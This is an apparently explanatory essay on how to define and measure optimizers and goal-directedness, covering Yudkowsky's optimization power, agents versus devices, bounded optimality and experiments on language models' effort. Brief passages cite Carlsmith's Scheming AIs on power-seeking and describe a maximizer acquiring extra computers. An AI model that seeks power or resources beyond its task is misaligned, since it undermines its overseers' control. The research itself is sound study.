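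Shah considered it a real loss that Flint's framework leaves out intent alignment. An AI is "intent aligned" if it is trying to do what its user wants, and Flint's definition doesn't refer to trying, goals or motivation. Flint suggested calling an AI intent aligned if it would achieve the user's goal in a large range of harmless environments, though perhaps not after unlikely mistakes or against powerful opposition. He admitted that this misses the spirit of the idea, which involves looking inside the AI to understand its goals, and Shah agreed.

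Shah gave the example that he might be able to lock up puppies in cages but wouldn't do it, so an observer who looked only at his behaviour couldn't tell that he was able to. Planner B is the opposite case, because it tries to find the best plan but runs out of time. Another planner might hand in the same plans, and recover from the same disturbances, because it only ever aimed for the best 16. Flint's test gives both planners the same result.

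## The view that an optimizer is whatever is best predicted as one

If we give both planners an extra hour in the morning, they may start to differ. The planner that was trying for the best plan should get closer to it, while the one that only aimed for the best 16 has no reason to change. Knowing a system's aim helps us predict what it will do in situations we haven't yet seen. Another view uses this to define optimizers, saying that a system is one if treating it as an optimizer predicts its behaviour better than any simpler account does.

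The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this way of treating a system the "intentional stance". We suppose that the system has beliefs and desires, and predict that it will do what a rational agent with those beliefs and desires would do. Under the "physical stance", we predict from the laws of physics and the way the system is built. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) discuss Dennett's examples of a falling stone and a thermostat in *Agents and Devices*. Newton's laws directly predict the stone's curved path, whereas saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves the path unexplained. The thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "if the room is colder than the setting, start heating" and the goal "keep the room close to the setting" are about equally simple.

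The last example is a game-playing computer. Orseau and colleagues use the network that proposes moves in AlphaGo. A mechanical description of this network is mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while the description "it wants to win at Go" is short and lets us predict much of its behavior. The short description works even when the network plays without AlphaGo's tree search, so on this view a system can be an optimizer without searching.

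### Paying for the hypothesis

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky proposes a test based on the length of a message. Suppose someone sends us a full description of what a system does. The sender can start by stating what the system wants and how powerful it is. This makes the message longer, but the rest can then be shorter because we can predict much of it. We should posit an optimizer only if the total is shorter. (Wentworth's code lengths express a goal that we have already chosen, rather than testing whether there is one.)

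For example, suppose a planner gets a new list of 1,024 plans every morning, in random order, and we already know each plan's length and value. Naming the chosen plan takes 10 bits, so a hundred mornings take 1,000 bits. If the planner always takes the shortest plan, stating that rule once, in perhaps 50 bits, is enough to identify every choice. If it picks at random from the best 64, we need the rule plus 6 bits a morning to say which plan it picked. The total is then about 650 bits, a saving of 350. Yudkowsky calls this kind of saving an "epistemic profit".

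He adds that a system counts as an optimizer only if no better description avoids talk of optimization, so his coin that always lands heads doesn't "want" heads. Planner A doesn't count either if the list never changes, because "it sends plan 1" is shorter than any statement about what A values. Claiming that a mind wanted a particular jumbled sequence of thirty tosses doesn't shorten the description, because describing the wish takes as many bits as describing the tosses. Describing a system by its goals is useful when we can't predict its steps but can predict a narrow final outcome, as with the friend who drives us to the airport.

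Under this condition, whether a system counts as an optimizer depends on the observer. Yudkowsky accepts that a powerful enough mind might model a human brain as moving parts and not need to treat humans as optimizers. That is awkward for anyone who wants to use the word to identify dangerous systems, because a system's effect on the world doesn't depend on who is observing it.

### Agents and devices

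Orseau and colleagues turn the choice between stances into a calculation. They describe a "device" directly, by a rule that gives an output for each input, and an "agent" by the function it optimizes. The observer starts by giving the two hypotheses equal probability, watches the system, and applies Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)].

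They tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent hypothesis covers four possible goals, one per balloon. The device hypothesis covers every table that chooses the next move from the last move and the kind of cell ahead, more than 100 trillion tables in total. Both hypotheses allow for mistakes. An agent makes a best move with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε, and the calculation averages over different values of ε.

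The table shows how badly each hypothesis predicted six paths. Each number is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the hypothesis assigned to the whole path, so lower is better.

| Path | Device | Agent | Better account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
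| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moves at random | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

On this view, a poor optimizer can be more clearly an optimizer than a perfect one. The triangle that took 66 steps wasted almost half of them, yet the odds are nearly 100,000 to 1 that it is an agent. The odds are only about 940 to 1 for the triangle that went straight to its balloon, because a table of reactions can imitate a short, direct path fairly easily but has more trouble with a long route to a balloon that is hard to reach.

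The results also depend on which hypotheses the observer includes. The triangle that changed balloons counts as an agent only because Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals. Without that allowance, the agent hypothesis scored 92.1, worse than the device hypothesis. The random path has a 92 per cent probability of coming from a device, but neither hypothesis explains it, since giving each of the four directions an equal chance would have scored 138.6, better than both.

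### A score for noisy maximizers

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree rather than a choice between two hypotheses. Its measure, "maximum entropy goal-directedness", is how much better we can predict a system's behavior by supposing it optimizes a certain utility function than by guessing at random.

They model agents at every level of competence, to avoid assuming that only perfect agents have goals. For each expected utility an agent could achieve, they take the most random behavior that achieves it. For a single decision, this is the Boltzmann optimizer of Cross and colleagues with all actions equally likely at the start. It chooses action a with probability proportional to e^(β·u(a)), where u(a) is the action's expected utility and β replaces the k used by Cross and colleagues. The score uses whichever β best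 predicts the real system.

The main example is a mouse with cheese to its left or right. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time.

1. A random guess gives each direction a probability of one half, so describing a move takes 1 bit.
2. The noisy maximizer that best predicts the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. If getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it −1, this means β ≈ 0.69.
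3. With this model, describing a move takes −(0.8 × log2 0.8 + 0.2 × log2 0.2) bits on average, which is about 0.722.
4. The score is the saving, 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits. (MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, which give 0.19.)

A mouse that is right 90 per cent of the time scores 0.53 bits, one that is always right scores 1, and one that moves at random scores 0. We can read the score as the evidence each move gives that the mouse is goal-directed rather than random. A hundred moves at 80 per cent accuracy would give about 28 bits, so even a mediocre agent soon becomes easy to distinguish from a random one.

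Doubling every utility doesn't affect the score, because the best β is then half as large. This avoids the problem of scale in attempts to put utilities into Yudkowsky's formula. The score is zero for any utility function that the system can't influence. But a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores a full bit for the goal of getting the cheese, because a negative β predicts the mouse's behavior perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues note that we could make the score negative whenever a system does worse than chance.

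### When mistakes follow a pattern

The measure treats every mistake as noise, but real mistakes often have a pattern. Suppose a mouse always goes towards the cheese in daylight and the wrong way in the dark, and it is dark one time in five. This mouse also scores 0.278 bits, although anyone who knows the pattern and whether it is dark can predict every move.

The pattern of mistakes can also make a different goal fit better. Suppose our four planners behave the same way every morning, and value falls by equal steps from each plan to the next. The table compares their scores for true value with those for a rival goal.

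| Planner | Bits for true value | Rival goal | Bits for rival goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | None fits better | – |
| B | 4.6 | The plan ranked 16th | 10 |
| C | 1.6 | The shortest distance | 10 |
| D | 3.6 | Any of the best 64 plans | 4 |

The rival goal is correct for C, which pursues distance, and for D, which accepts any of the best 64 plans, but it is wrong for B. B is trying to find the best plan and always runs out of time at the same point, yet the absurd goal of coming 16th scores higher on the measure. With an extra hour, B would do better, which the absurd goal would fail to predict. So someone using the measure can mistake a regular limitation for a preference, at least until they observe the system under other conditions.

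Even random mistakes can fit the model poorly. MacDermott and colleagues tested their measure on a grid with a cliff along the top edge and a wind that sometimes blows the agent towards it. An agent that always made the best move scored 37.8 for the reward it was pursuing. When it moved at random one time in ten, its score fell to 2.4. They also used a neural network to find the utility function that best predicted each agent, and those scores fell only from 34.3 to 26.1. Random mistakes probably fit poorly because the modelled maximizer rarely makes serious mistakes, whereas an agent that moves at random does so as often beside a cliff as anywhere else.

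Language models also make systematic mistakes. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B navigate to a goal square on small grids. In one test they added a useless key. The model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves went towards it. They suggest that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. If we score the model only on reaching the goal square, these moves look like random errors.

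### Changing the effects of an action

An observer who watches only what a system does can also be fooled by luck. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is the best possible rock for stopping the water. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world in a different way. The rock isn't an agent by this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

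One of their examples is a mouse on ice. It chooses to go left or right, and ends up on the side it chose 75 per cent of the time and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left with probability 0.30. If the ice were so slippery that the mouse went the wrong way 75 per cent of the time, these probabilities would swap. A mouse that was choosing a direction to get the cheese would start choosing left once it learned of the change, while a mouse that simply liked turning right would keep choosing right.

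By this test, a thermostat isn't an agent, because if we rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. The thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. Kenton and colleagues also say that for most systems trained by reinforcement learning, the training process is an agent but the finished policy generally isn't, because it no longer adapts. Planner A's note likewise passes the test only when taken together with the person who would rewrite it.

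Kenton and colleagues argue that their definition also avoids a difficulty with Orseau and colleagues' approach. When a system makes only a single yes-or-no choice, the description of its behaviour is already so short that no hypothesis about goals can shorten it. But we can still ask whether the system would have chosen differently.

MacDermott and colleagues object that the method requires someone to label some variables as "mechanisms", the settings that determine how other variables behave. The same mouse can count as an agent or not depending on whether the diagram includes those labels. They also prefer a score to a yes-or-no answer. But they accept that their own measure covers only the situations in which we observe a system, and that experiments like those of Kenton and colleagues might separate real goals from ones that merely happen to fit the observed behaviour. Such an experiment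 could rule out B's supposed wish to come 16th.

### Some goal fits any behaviour

The best-known objection to the predictive view is that it is trivial, because we can always find a utility function that fits what a system does. If we give a utility of 1 to whatever the system does and 0 to everything else, even a stone maximizes utility perfectly by lying where it is. Flint had the same worry about rankings.

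*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) gives a formal version of this view. They attribute to a system a goal and a belief about its surroundings, and test whether its behaviour gives it the best chance of reaching the goal if the belief is true. Every system passes for some choice of goal and belief. For example, if the attributed belief is that success is certain whatever the system does, all behaviour is equally good. A stricter test requires a goal and belief for which the system's behaviour is the only best one. Every deterministic system still passes, so this test excludes only systems that behave partly at random.

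Requiring the beliefs to make sense over time doesn't remove the problem either. If we ignore limits on memory, we can always attribute beliefs that update on new evidence by a version of Bayes' rule, though, oddly, the system must update as if it hadn't yet succeeded. McGregor and colleagues don't see having so many interpretations as a defect. They think an observer chooses both whether to take the intentional stance and how to apply it. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) also looks for consistency with beliefs and goals instead of comparing predictions. It tests a system against a specific decision problem in which the agent can't see everything, but someone has to supply that problem.

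One reply to the objection is to penalize complexity, as Yudkowsky does. A goal made up to match a long series of actions takes about as long to describe as the actions themselves, so it doesn't shorten the description. This works well against the jumbled coin tosses, but less well for separating agents from devices, because a device can contain a planning program. Suppose we penalize each hypothesis by the length of the shortest program that expresses it. If we can describe something as an agent with a goal, we can also describe it as a device that runs a general planner with that goal. The device description is longer by at most the length of the planner, however much behaviour we observe.

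Orseau and colleagues also consider penalizing devices for computing time, which would increase the penalty on a device with a planner inside it. But the agent hypothesis isn't penalized for the time its planning takes, so everything may then look like an agent. They suggest compensating by, for example, doubling the penalty for the length of the goal's description. Whether a system counts as an agent then depends partly on a penalty that somebody chose.

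The other reply is to restrict the goals we consider. Orseau and colleagues allowed only four in their experiment. MacDermott and colleagues let the observer choose which variables a goal may refer to, but advise leaving out the system's own actions, because otherwise every deterministic system gets the maximum score. They say that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would therefore tell us little.

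Limiting the possible goals to a short list excludes made-up goals, but it can exclude real ones too. If a system pursues a goal that isn't on the list, its score may be misleadingly low. The triangle that follows walls might look more like an agent if "avoid walls" were on the list. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat a high score as evidence of goal-directedness, but not a low score as evidence against it. The short list keeps the view from being trivial, because most behaviour fits such a list badly, but we have to justify the choice of goals on other grounds.

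### Is there a fact of the matter?

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether by watching a system's behaviour or by looking inside it. A measurement only shows how well a system fits the model we chose for it.

Some of their cases against behavioural measures are puzzles they think are easy to fix. In a maze with no cheese, every path is equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse looking for it behaves no differently from one that wanders about. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives both mice a score of 0, which is reasonable if the score measures evidence that a mouse is looking for cheese, because that maze provides none.

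A harder problem is how finely to specify a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want this piece or any piece, and might want to eat it now or keep it for later. In the cliff experiments, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal area from one square to four. The best agent's score for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because an easier goal gives less evidence of trying. The neural network's score stayed at about 35, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares and a goal limited to those squares predicted its behavior better, although nobody had given the agent that narrower goal.

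The measure also does not reliably distinguish ends from means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system affects one variable only through another, it scores at least as high for the intermediate variable as for the final one. For instance, a planner that can affect profits only through delivery times will score at least as high for delivery times as for profits.

Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that the usual models fail when agents respond to each other. If two mice compete for one piece of cheese, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do. A mouse that walks away from the cheese may be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell. Methods from game theory can handle small cases, but the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

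Looking inside the system has other difficulties. Different systems can pursue the same goal through different mechanisms, and a goal may depend on facts outside the system, as when a mouse has learned to find cheese but represents only "something yellow". To test whether goals show up inside a system, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about goals in general, because the networks only sorted data points into classes and the classifiers were given raw weights. Bush and colleagues found usable plans in the Sokoban agent by studying its activity while it played.

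Arghal and colleagues cite this criticism and respond by combining the two methods. They agree that behaviour alone isn't enough, since a model may fail because it has misread the map rather than because it lacks the goal. They trained classifiers on the activity of GPT-OSS-20B to reconstruct where the model represented the walls, the goal and itself. The reconstructed maps were about 70 to 75 per cent accurate. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed map.

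This suggests that many of the model's errors come from an imprecise internal map of the grid. Some of the agreement is probably chance, because on an open grid two of the four moves are often equally good. Changing the model's internal activity didn't reliably change its moves, so the researchers haven't shown that the model acts on these maps. Their method also starts from a goal they gave the model, so it doesn't show how finely to specify an unknown goal.

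Other researchers still treat goals as real features of a mind. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes having a goal as having a mental state that directs behaviour towards what is likely to achieve it. If that is right, B has a goal whether or not it is useful to say so. Rajcic and Søgaard allow that the measures can be useful if users state their assumptions. Two people who agree on the variables, the possible goals and the model of mistakes will get the same score for the same behaviour. The disagreement is about whether any of those choices is right.

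### Clean and messy goals

Even if we can predict a system well by assuming it has a certain goal, the system may contain nothing that corresponds neatly to that goal. In *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith distinguishes "clean" from "messy" goal-directedness. A clean system has a "goal slot" and a separate engine that can pursue whatever goal is in the slot, much like Flint's retargetable robot. In a messy system, the apparent goal emerges from many interacting habits, impulses and rules of thumb, and goals are hard to separate from beliefs or skills.

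Whether a system reasons about its goal or follows rules that happen to serve it affects how far we can trust our predictions. Carlsmith calls behaviour "sphex-ish" if it seems to serve a goal but depends on rules that stop serving it when circumstances change a little. A bond trader with good instincts may do better than one who reasons through every trade, but the same instincts could fail in cryptocurrency. In the bond market, "wants to make money" predicts both traders well, and we would only find out how they differ after they started trading cryptocurrency.

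Carlsmith places humans somewhere in the middle, since they act partly from habit and partly from explicit reasoning, as Millidge also noted. He expects AI systems around human level to remain somewhat messy, because rules of thumb are fast and work well in familiar situations. He doesn't find this reassuring, since humans are messy too and still seek power. But he thinks discussions of AI risk may rely too heavily on the model of an expected utility maximizer, and he lists this among his top candidates for how the field could be substantially mistaken.

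In a messy system, goals and abilities may also depend on each other. Carlsmith imagines two equally able people who apply for a job on a factory farm. Bob cares deeply about animals and wants the wages to donate to animal charities. Fred is indifferent to animals and loves doing the work efficiently. Both are trying to do the job well, but Fred will probably do it better, because Bob's compassion will distract him and make him handle the animals more gently. Bob's aim and general ability are therefore not enough to predict how well he will do.

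## Whether an agent that misses the best option is still an optimizer

Planner B has a similar problem to Bob's. It aims for the best plan, runs out of time and hands in plan 16, although the best plan, plan 1, was also on the list. A maximizer takes the best available option, so B seems to fail if plan 1 was available to it, which isn't obvious. Someone who doesn't know the combination to a lock can dial any number, including the right one, but can't open the lock just by deciding to. Similarly, B could have handed in plan 1, but it didn't know that plan 1 was the best.

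The strict definition doesn't account for this difficulty. Under it, an agent is a maximizer only if it takes the option with the highest expected value given its beliefs. The agent still qualifies if those beliefs turn out to be wrong, but not if it has all the facts and misses the best option because it hasn't finished working out what follows from them, as B does.

The advantage of the strict answer is that we can often work out what the best option must be like without knowing how an agent searches. A plan in which a van drives past a customer and comes back an hour later for no reason can't be the best one, because we could improve it. Plan 16 might include such a detour. The disadvantage is that almost no agent qualifies as an optimizer once a problem is hard, while an agent that picks at random qualifies on any morning it happens to pick plan 1.

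### Improvement without a guarantee

In the programmer's looser usage, B is an optimizer but not a maximizer. The same is true of tabu search, a common method that moves from one solution to a similar one and keeps a list of recent solutions it may not return to, which helps it escape local optima. It usually finds a solution much better than the one it started with, but it isn't guaranteed to find the best one.

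This distinction matters for arguments about AI. If the best plan for some goal starts with acquiring more computers, a maximizer will acquire them, but an optimizer will do so only if its search finds that plan or another that includes the same step.

### Counting the cost of thinking

Another answer is that B does maximize, if we count the time and effort its thinking takes. This idea grew out of the work of the economist Herbert Simon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes his 1955 aim to "replace the global rationality of economic man" with behaviour that real organisms could manage with the information and computing ability they have. Simon mainly studied agents that stop searching when an option meets a preset standard. The mathematician I. J. Good kept the idea of maximizing, but counted the time and effort of deliberation against the value the agent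 maximizes.

Suppose value falls by one unit from each delivery plan to the next, B checks plans in random order, and each check costs a quarter of a unit in wages and delay. The best of n checked plans has an average rank of 1,025/(n + 1). The 63rd check improves the average rank by 0.254, slightly more than it costs, and the 64th by only 0.246. So B should stop after 63 checks, when the best plan it has found will rank 16th on average. It then loses about 15 units by missing plan 1 and spends about 16 on checking, a total of 31. Checking the whole list would find plan 1 but cost 256 units.

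This doesn't excuse every miss. If B stopped after ten checks, it would lose about 95 units in all. But just as we can find a goal to fit any behaviour, we can make any stopping point look ideal if we choose how many units each check uses up after seeing what B did. If each check used up eight units, for instance, stopping after ten would be exactly right. So the claim that B maximizes has content only if we find out that number independently.

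Even when each check loses B a quarter of a unit, B could do better than always making 63 checks. If it can tell from a plan's value roughly where the plan ranks, it could stop at the first one it finds among the best 22, and its total loss would average about 22 units instead of 31. Whether B maximizes therefore also depends on which search methods we compare it with.

### The best program for a machine

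Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), make that comparison exact. They start from perfect rationality, which they define as

f_opt = argmax over f of V(f, E).

Here f is an agent function, which specifies an action for every sequence of observations, E is a set of environments with a probability for each, and V is the expected utility of the outcome. But no real machine can produce the best actions in time. A chess program that searched every line of play to the end would eventually find the right move, but it might take 10^50 times too long and would lose on the clock.

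Good's proposal was to choose the best combination of calculations and action for each decision. Russell and Subramanian object that working out which calculations to do is often harder than the original problem. Their alternative is "bounded optimality", which requires the best program that a given machine can run:

l_opt = argmax over l in L_M of V(l, M, E).

M is the machine, L_M is the set of all programs it can run, and V is now the expected utility of running program l on M. V already accounts for delay, because it includes the effects of answering late. For a computer with 8 megabytes of memory, there are 2^(2^26) possible programs. Far fewer play legal chess, and at least one of those has the best expected results under tournament conditions, though Russell and Subramanian have not identified which.

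They do find the best program for much simpler machines. One has three procedures for choosing an action. The first takes 2 seconds and gives a result worth 0.2, the second takes 5 seconds and gives 0.5, and the third takes 7 seconds and gives 0.7. If the machine has exactly 8 seconds, it should run the third. Now suppose the deadline may fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds, with equal probability. Running the first procedure and then the second has an expected value of 0.25:

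- With probability 0.2, the deadline falls in the first 2 seconds and the machine has nothing to offer.
- With probability 0.5, it falls between 2 and 7 seconds, and the machine gets 0.2.
- With probability 0.3, it falls after that, and the machine gets 0.5.

No other sequence does better, and running the third procedure alone gives only 0.21. So a bounded-optimal machine may never use its best procedure.

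This machine doesn't weigh anything up, since its program is a fixed list of two procedures. Russell and Subramanian treat the utility function as external to the agent. It defines the designer's problem, and the program needn't contain any representation of it. The argmax is over programs, so whoever chooses the program does the maximizing. If B's program is the best one for its machine, it is a "maximizer" in the mathematician's sense, the point at which a function peaks. Planner A's note could also be one, if the list of plans never changes and the machine has room for only one line. Bounded optimality can therefore justify B's behaviour, but it doesn't settle whether B is itself an optimizer.

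People who use language models now choose programs and thinking time in much this way. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, which come in several sizes with adjustable reasoning effort, to judge the work of AI agents that operate computers. On a limited budget, a smaller model with more reasoning often beat a larger one with less, and cost less. More reasoning usually helped, but some models did better with none than with a little, and two of them got worse at judging whether a subgoal was feasible when they reasoned more, apparently because they became too optimistic.

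### Deciding how long to decide

Requiring an agent to account for the time it spends thinking seems to start a regress. To stop at the right time, B must work out how long to search. That also takes time, so B must first decide how long to spend on it, and so on. If B stops at some level without having worked out that it should, it hasn't maximized.

The regress often matters less in practice, because the stakes can shrink at each level. In the example with the quarter-unit checks, stopping anywhere between 40 and 100 checks leaves B at most 3.4 units worse off than stopping at 63. If B already knows to stop somewhere in that range, it can't gain more than 3.4 units by calculating further, so it shouldn't use more than that on the calculation. But this assumes B knows roughly how quickly returns diminish. If it doesn't, deciding when to stop may be harder than the search.

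Bounded optimality removes the regress from the agent, because a program that always stops after 63 checks doesn't have to contain the calculation that led to 63. But the designer had to decide how long to look for a good program, so the regress returns at the design stage. Russell and Subramanian reduce what the designer must know by using a program that runs, in turn, procedures suited to deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on. With the three procedures above, on a machine four times as fast, this program gets 0.2 after half a second and 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. It is then always at least as good as the program designed for the random deadline on the original machine, which needs 2 seconds to get 0.2 and 7 to get 0.5. The faster machine therefore makes up for the designer not knowing the deadline. To stop, the program still needs either a signal that the deadline has arrived or a preset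 standard for a good enough result.

Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, argues that the regress can be closed. He continues it beyond every finite level and gets a model of everything the agent perceives as an option, including every way to refine its perceptions. In that model the agent must choose the option it perceives as best, so we can consistently describe an agent of limited rationality as choosing optimally. This preserves the economist's model but makes "optimal" much weaker. B chose optimally in this sense when it handed in plan 16, and would still have chosen optimally if it had perceived much less.

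Mongin's *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?* discusses the regress while questioning whether an agent that optimizes is thereby rational. Thorstad's *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* (2022) defends "level separation", which means assessing an action separately from the deliberation behind it. We could then say that B was right to stop searching when it did, even though plan 16 was the wrong plan. People talk in a similar way about a doctor who had to act quickly. On this view, "did B maximize?" has different answers for B's search and for the plan it chose.

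### Results and effort

Yudkowsky's bits measure the result of a search but not the effort it took. The simplest search, which draws n options at random and keeps the best, shows how the two are related. Suppose the ranking is continuous, so there are no ties, and the baseline is a single random draw. Let u be the probability that the baseline draw does at least as well as a given option, so that the option scores −log2 u bits.

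1. For one random draw, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The quantity −ln u then behaves like the waiting time for an event that happens once a minute on average.
2. The best of n draws has the smallest u and so the largest −ln u. Its expected value is the average wait until the last of n such events has happened.
3. With n events still to come, the first takes 1/n minutes on average. The next takes 1/(n − 1), and so on until the last takes 1. The total is H_n = 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n.
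4. Dividing by ln 2 converts this to bits, so the expected optimization power is H_n / ln 2.

One draw gives 1.4 bits, ten give 4.2, a hundred give about 7.5 and a million give 20.8. Once the number of draws is large, doubling it adds only about one bit.

Exhaustive search gets the highest possible score on any finite list, however long it takes. With twenty towns to visit, the best route scores about 60 bits. A computer that checked a million routes a second would need about 77,000 years to try them all, whereas a random search on the same computer would reach almost 21 bits in the first second. The measure penalizes slowness indirectly, since a planner that hasn't finished when the vans leave has no result to score. An algorithm therefore has a score only when it runs on particular hardware with a particular deadline.

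Planners with equal scores can also have done very different amounts of work. One may get 7.5 bits by drawing a hundred plans, another by knowing the streets and looking at three, and a third by luck on its first draw. To tell whether a planner tried, we have to compare its result with what it could have achieved.

### Why an agent misses

B might hand in plan 16 because it ran out of time, because its map was wrong, or because it didn't try very hard. We can distinguish these explanations by changing one thing at a time.

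| Why B hands in plan 16 | With an extra hour | With a correct map | Told that the result matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| It ran out of time | Does better | Little change | Little change |
| It had a wrong map | Little change | Does better | Little change |
| It didn't try hard | Little change | Little change | May do better |

Under the strict definition, an agent that misses the best option can be a maximizer only if its model of the world is wrong, and then only of expected value. If it compared every plan and chose the one that looked best according to its model, it made no mistake in choosing.

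When Arghal and colleagues reconstructed a language model's internal map of a grid, more than half of the model's wrong moves were right according to that map. The share varied from 88.4 per cent on grids with few walls to 37.4 per cent in mazes, so a wrong map explains much less where the task is hardest. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real grid slightly better than the reconstructed one, at about 87 per cent against 82.5 per cent. The researchers suggest this is because they reduced a blurred map to a single location each for the model and the goal. Without a better reconstruction, we can't tell how many of the remaining errors come from false beliefs.

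### Do language models use the abilities they have?

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate a lack of trying from a lack of ability. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

GD = (R − R0) / (Rc − R0).

R is the model's average result, R0 is the average result of acting at random, and Rc is the result we would expect if the model fully used its measured abilities. A score of 1 means full use, and 0 means the model did no better than chance.

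In one task, a model builds the tallest tower it can from two blocks, choosing from four that are each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. A random pair averages 15 centimetres and the best pair averages 17. Suppose a model measures well enough to average 16.8 but actually averages 16.2. Its score is its actual gain over a random pair divided by the gain its measuring skill allows, which is 1.2/1.8, or 0.67. A model that measured less well and could average only 16.2 would score 1 for the same towers. So a best-attempt optimizer can get a full score while missing the best option.

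To estimate Rc, Everitt and colleagues first tested each ability separately. They asked a model to estimate the height of a single block from as many noisy readings as it liked, and recorded its errors. They then simulated the tower task 10,000 times, adding recorded errors to the true heights and choosing the two blocks that looked tallest.

They used four main tasks:

- Information Gathering: measure the blocks and build the tallest two-block tower.
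- Cognitive Effort: given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible.
- Plan and Execute: also build the two towers, with a 20 per cent chance that an action is replaced by a random one and a 20 per cent chance that a distracting Wikipedia extract appears.
- Combined: do all this without being told the heights.

They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, using three, four or five blocks and running each setting 30 times. The models, which ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are all old now.

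Several models scored full marks on Cognitive Effort, but most fell short on tasks that required measuring. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full use of their abilities, and the remaining gap was too small to be certain of. Every model took significantly fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably take several readings, but it took no more and built a worse pair of towers than it could have.

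High performance and high goal-directedness didn't always go together. No model did Plan and Execute perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as well as their separate abilities allowed. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified arrangement, but did no better than other models when they also had to choose it, so they scored lower on goal-directedness. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the subtasks one by one in a single conversation than when they had to organize the whole task themselves, so long conversations weren't the main cause of the shortfall.

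Everitt and colleagues also changed Gemini 2.0 Flash's instructions for the Information Gathering task. Telling it to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that the answer didn't matter made them worse, especially with five blocks. They report that even with encouragement, the model performed far below what it could have achieved. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that the same model scored close to the maximum on average, so the size of the remaining gap is uncertain.

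The method depends on models putting more effort into small tasks than into large ones. If a model makes little effort even when measuring a single block, the method will underestimate its ability and give it too high a score. A model also has to understand how the small tasks fit together. In three of the four tasks, the models needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. Without the hint, a failure to plan could have been mistaken for a lack of effort.

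It is also unclear what counts as the model's goal. Developers may have trained these models to keep answers short and finish quickly. A model that takes one reading per block might then be reasonably trading some accuracy for brevity, as B does when each check has a price. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that they measure only how far a model pursues the goal in its instructions. A model could therefore score low while fully pursuing some other mixture of goals.

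### Newer models and stronger prompts

Later studies of effort test whether models can do better when asked, though they don't repeat this comparison with measured ability. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, gave seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, four kinds of writing and translation task. Adding a strong appeal to do well improved the work in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task. Leaving out ties, a blinded panel of language models preferred the work done after the appeal 76.8 per cent of the time. So these models also had ability they didn't use by default. Part of the gain may be superficial, though, because the appeal made the answers longer and the judges tended to prefer longer ones.

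The researchers then tried to motivate the models with things they seemed to want. They had each model choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries, and fitted a utility function that predicted 94 per cent of its other choices. They then told the model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won a competition. Work done for a high-ranked outcome beat work done for a low-ranked one only 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. If the models were holding back effort until something made it worthwhile, we would expect the better prize to help. The result fits better with the idea that models take an appeal to do well as a sign of what kind of answer to produce. Work done for an openly harmful cause did worse, winning only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with work done for no cause.

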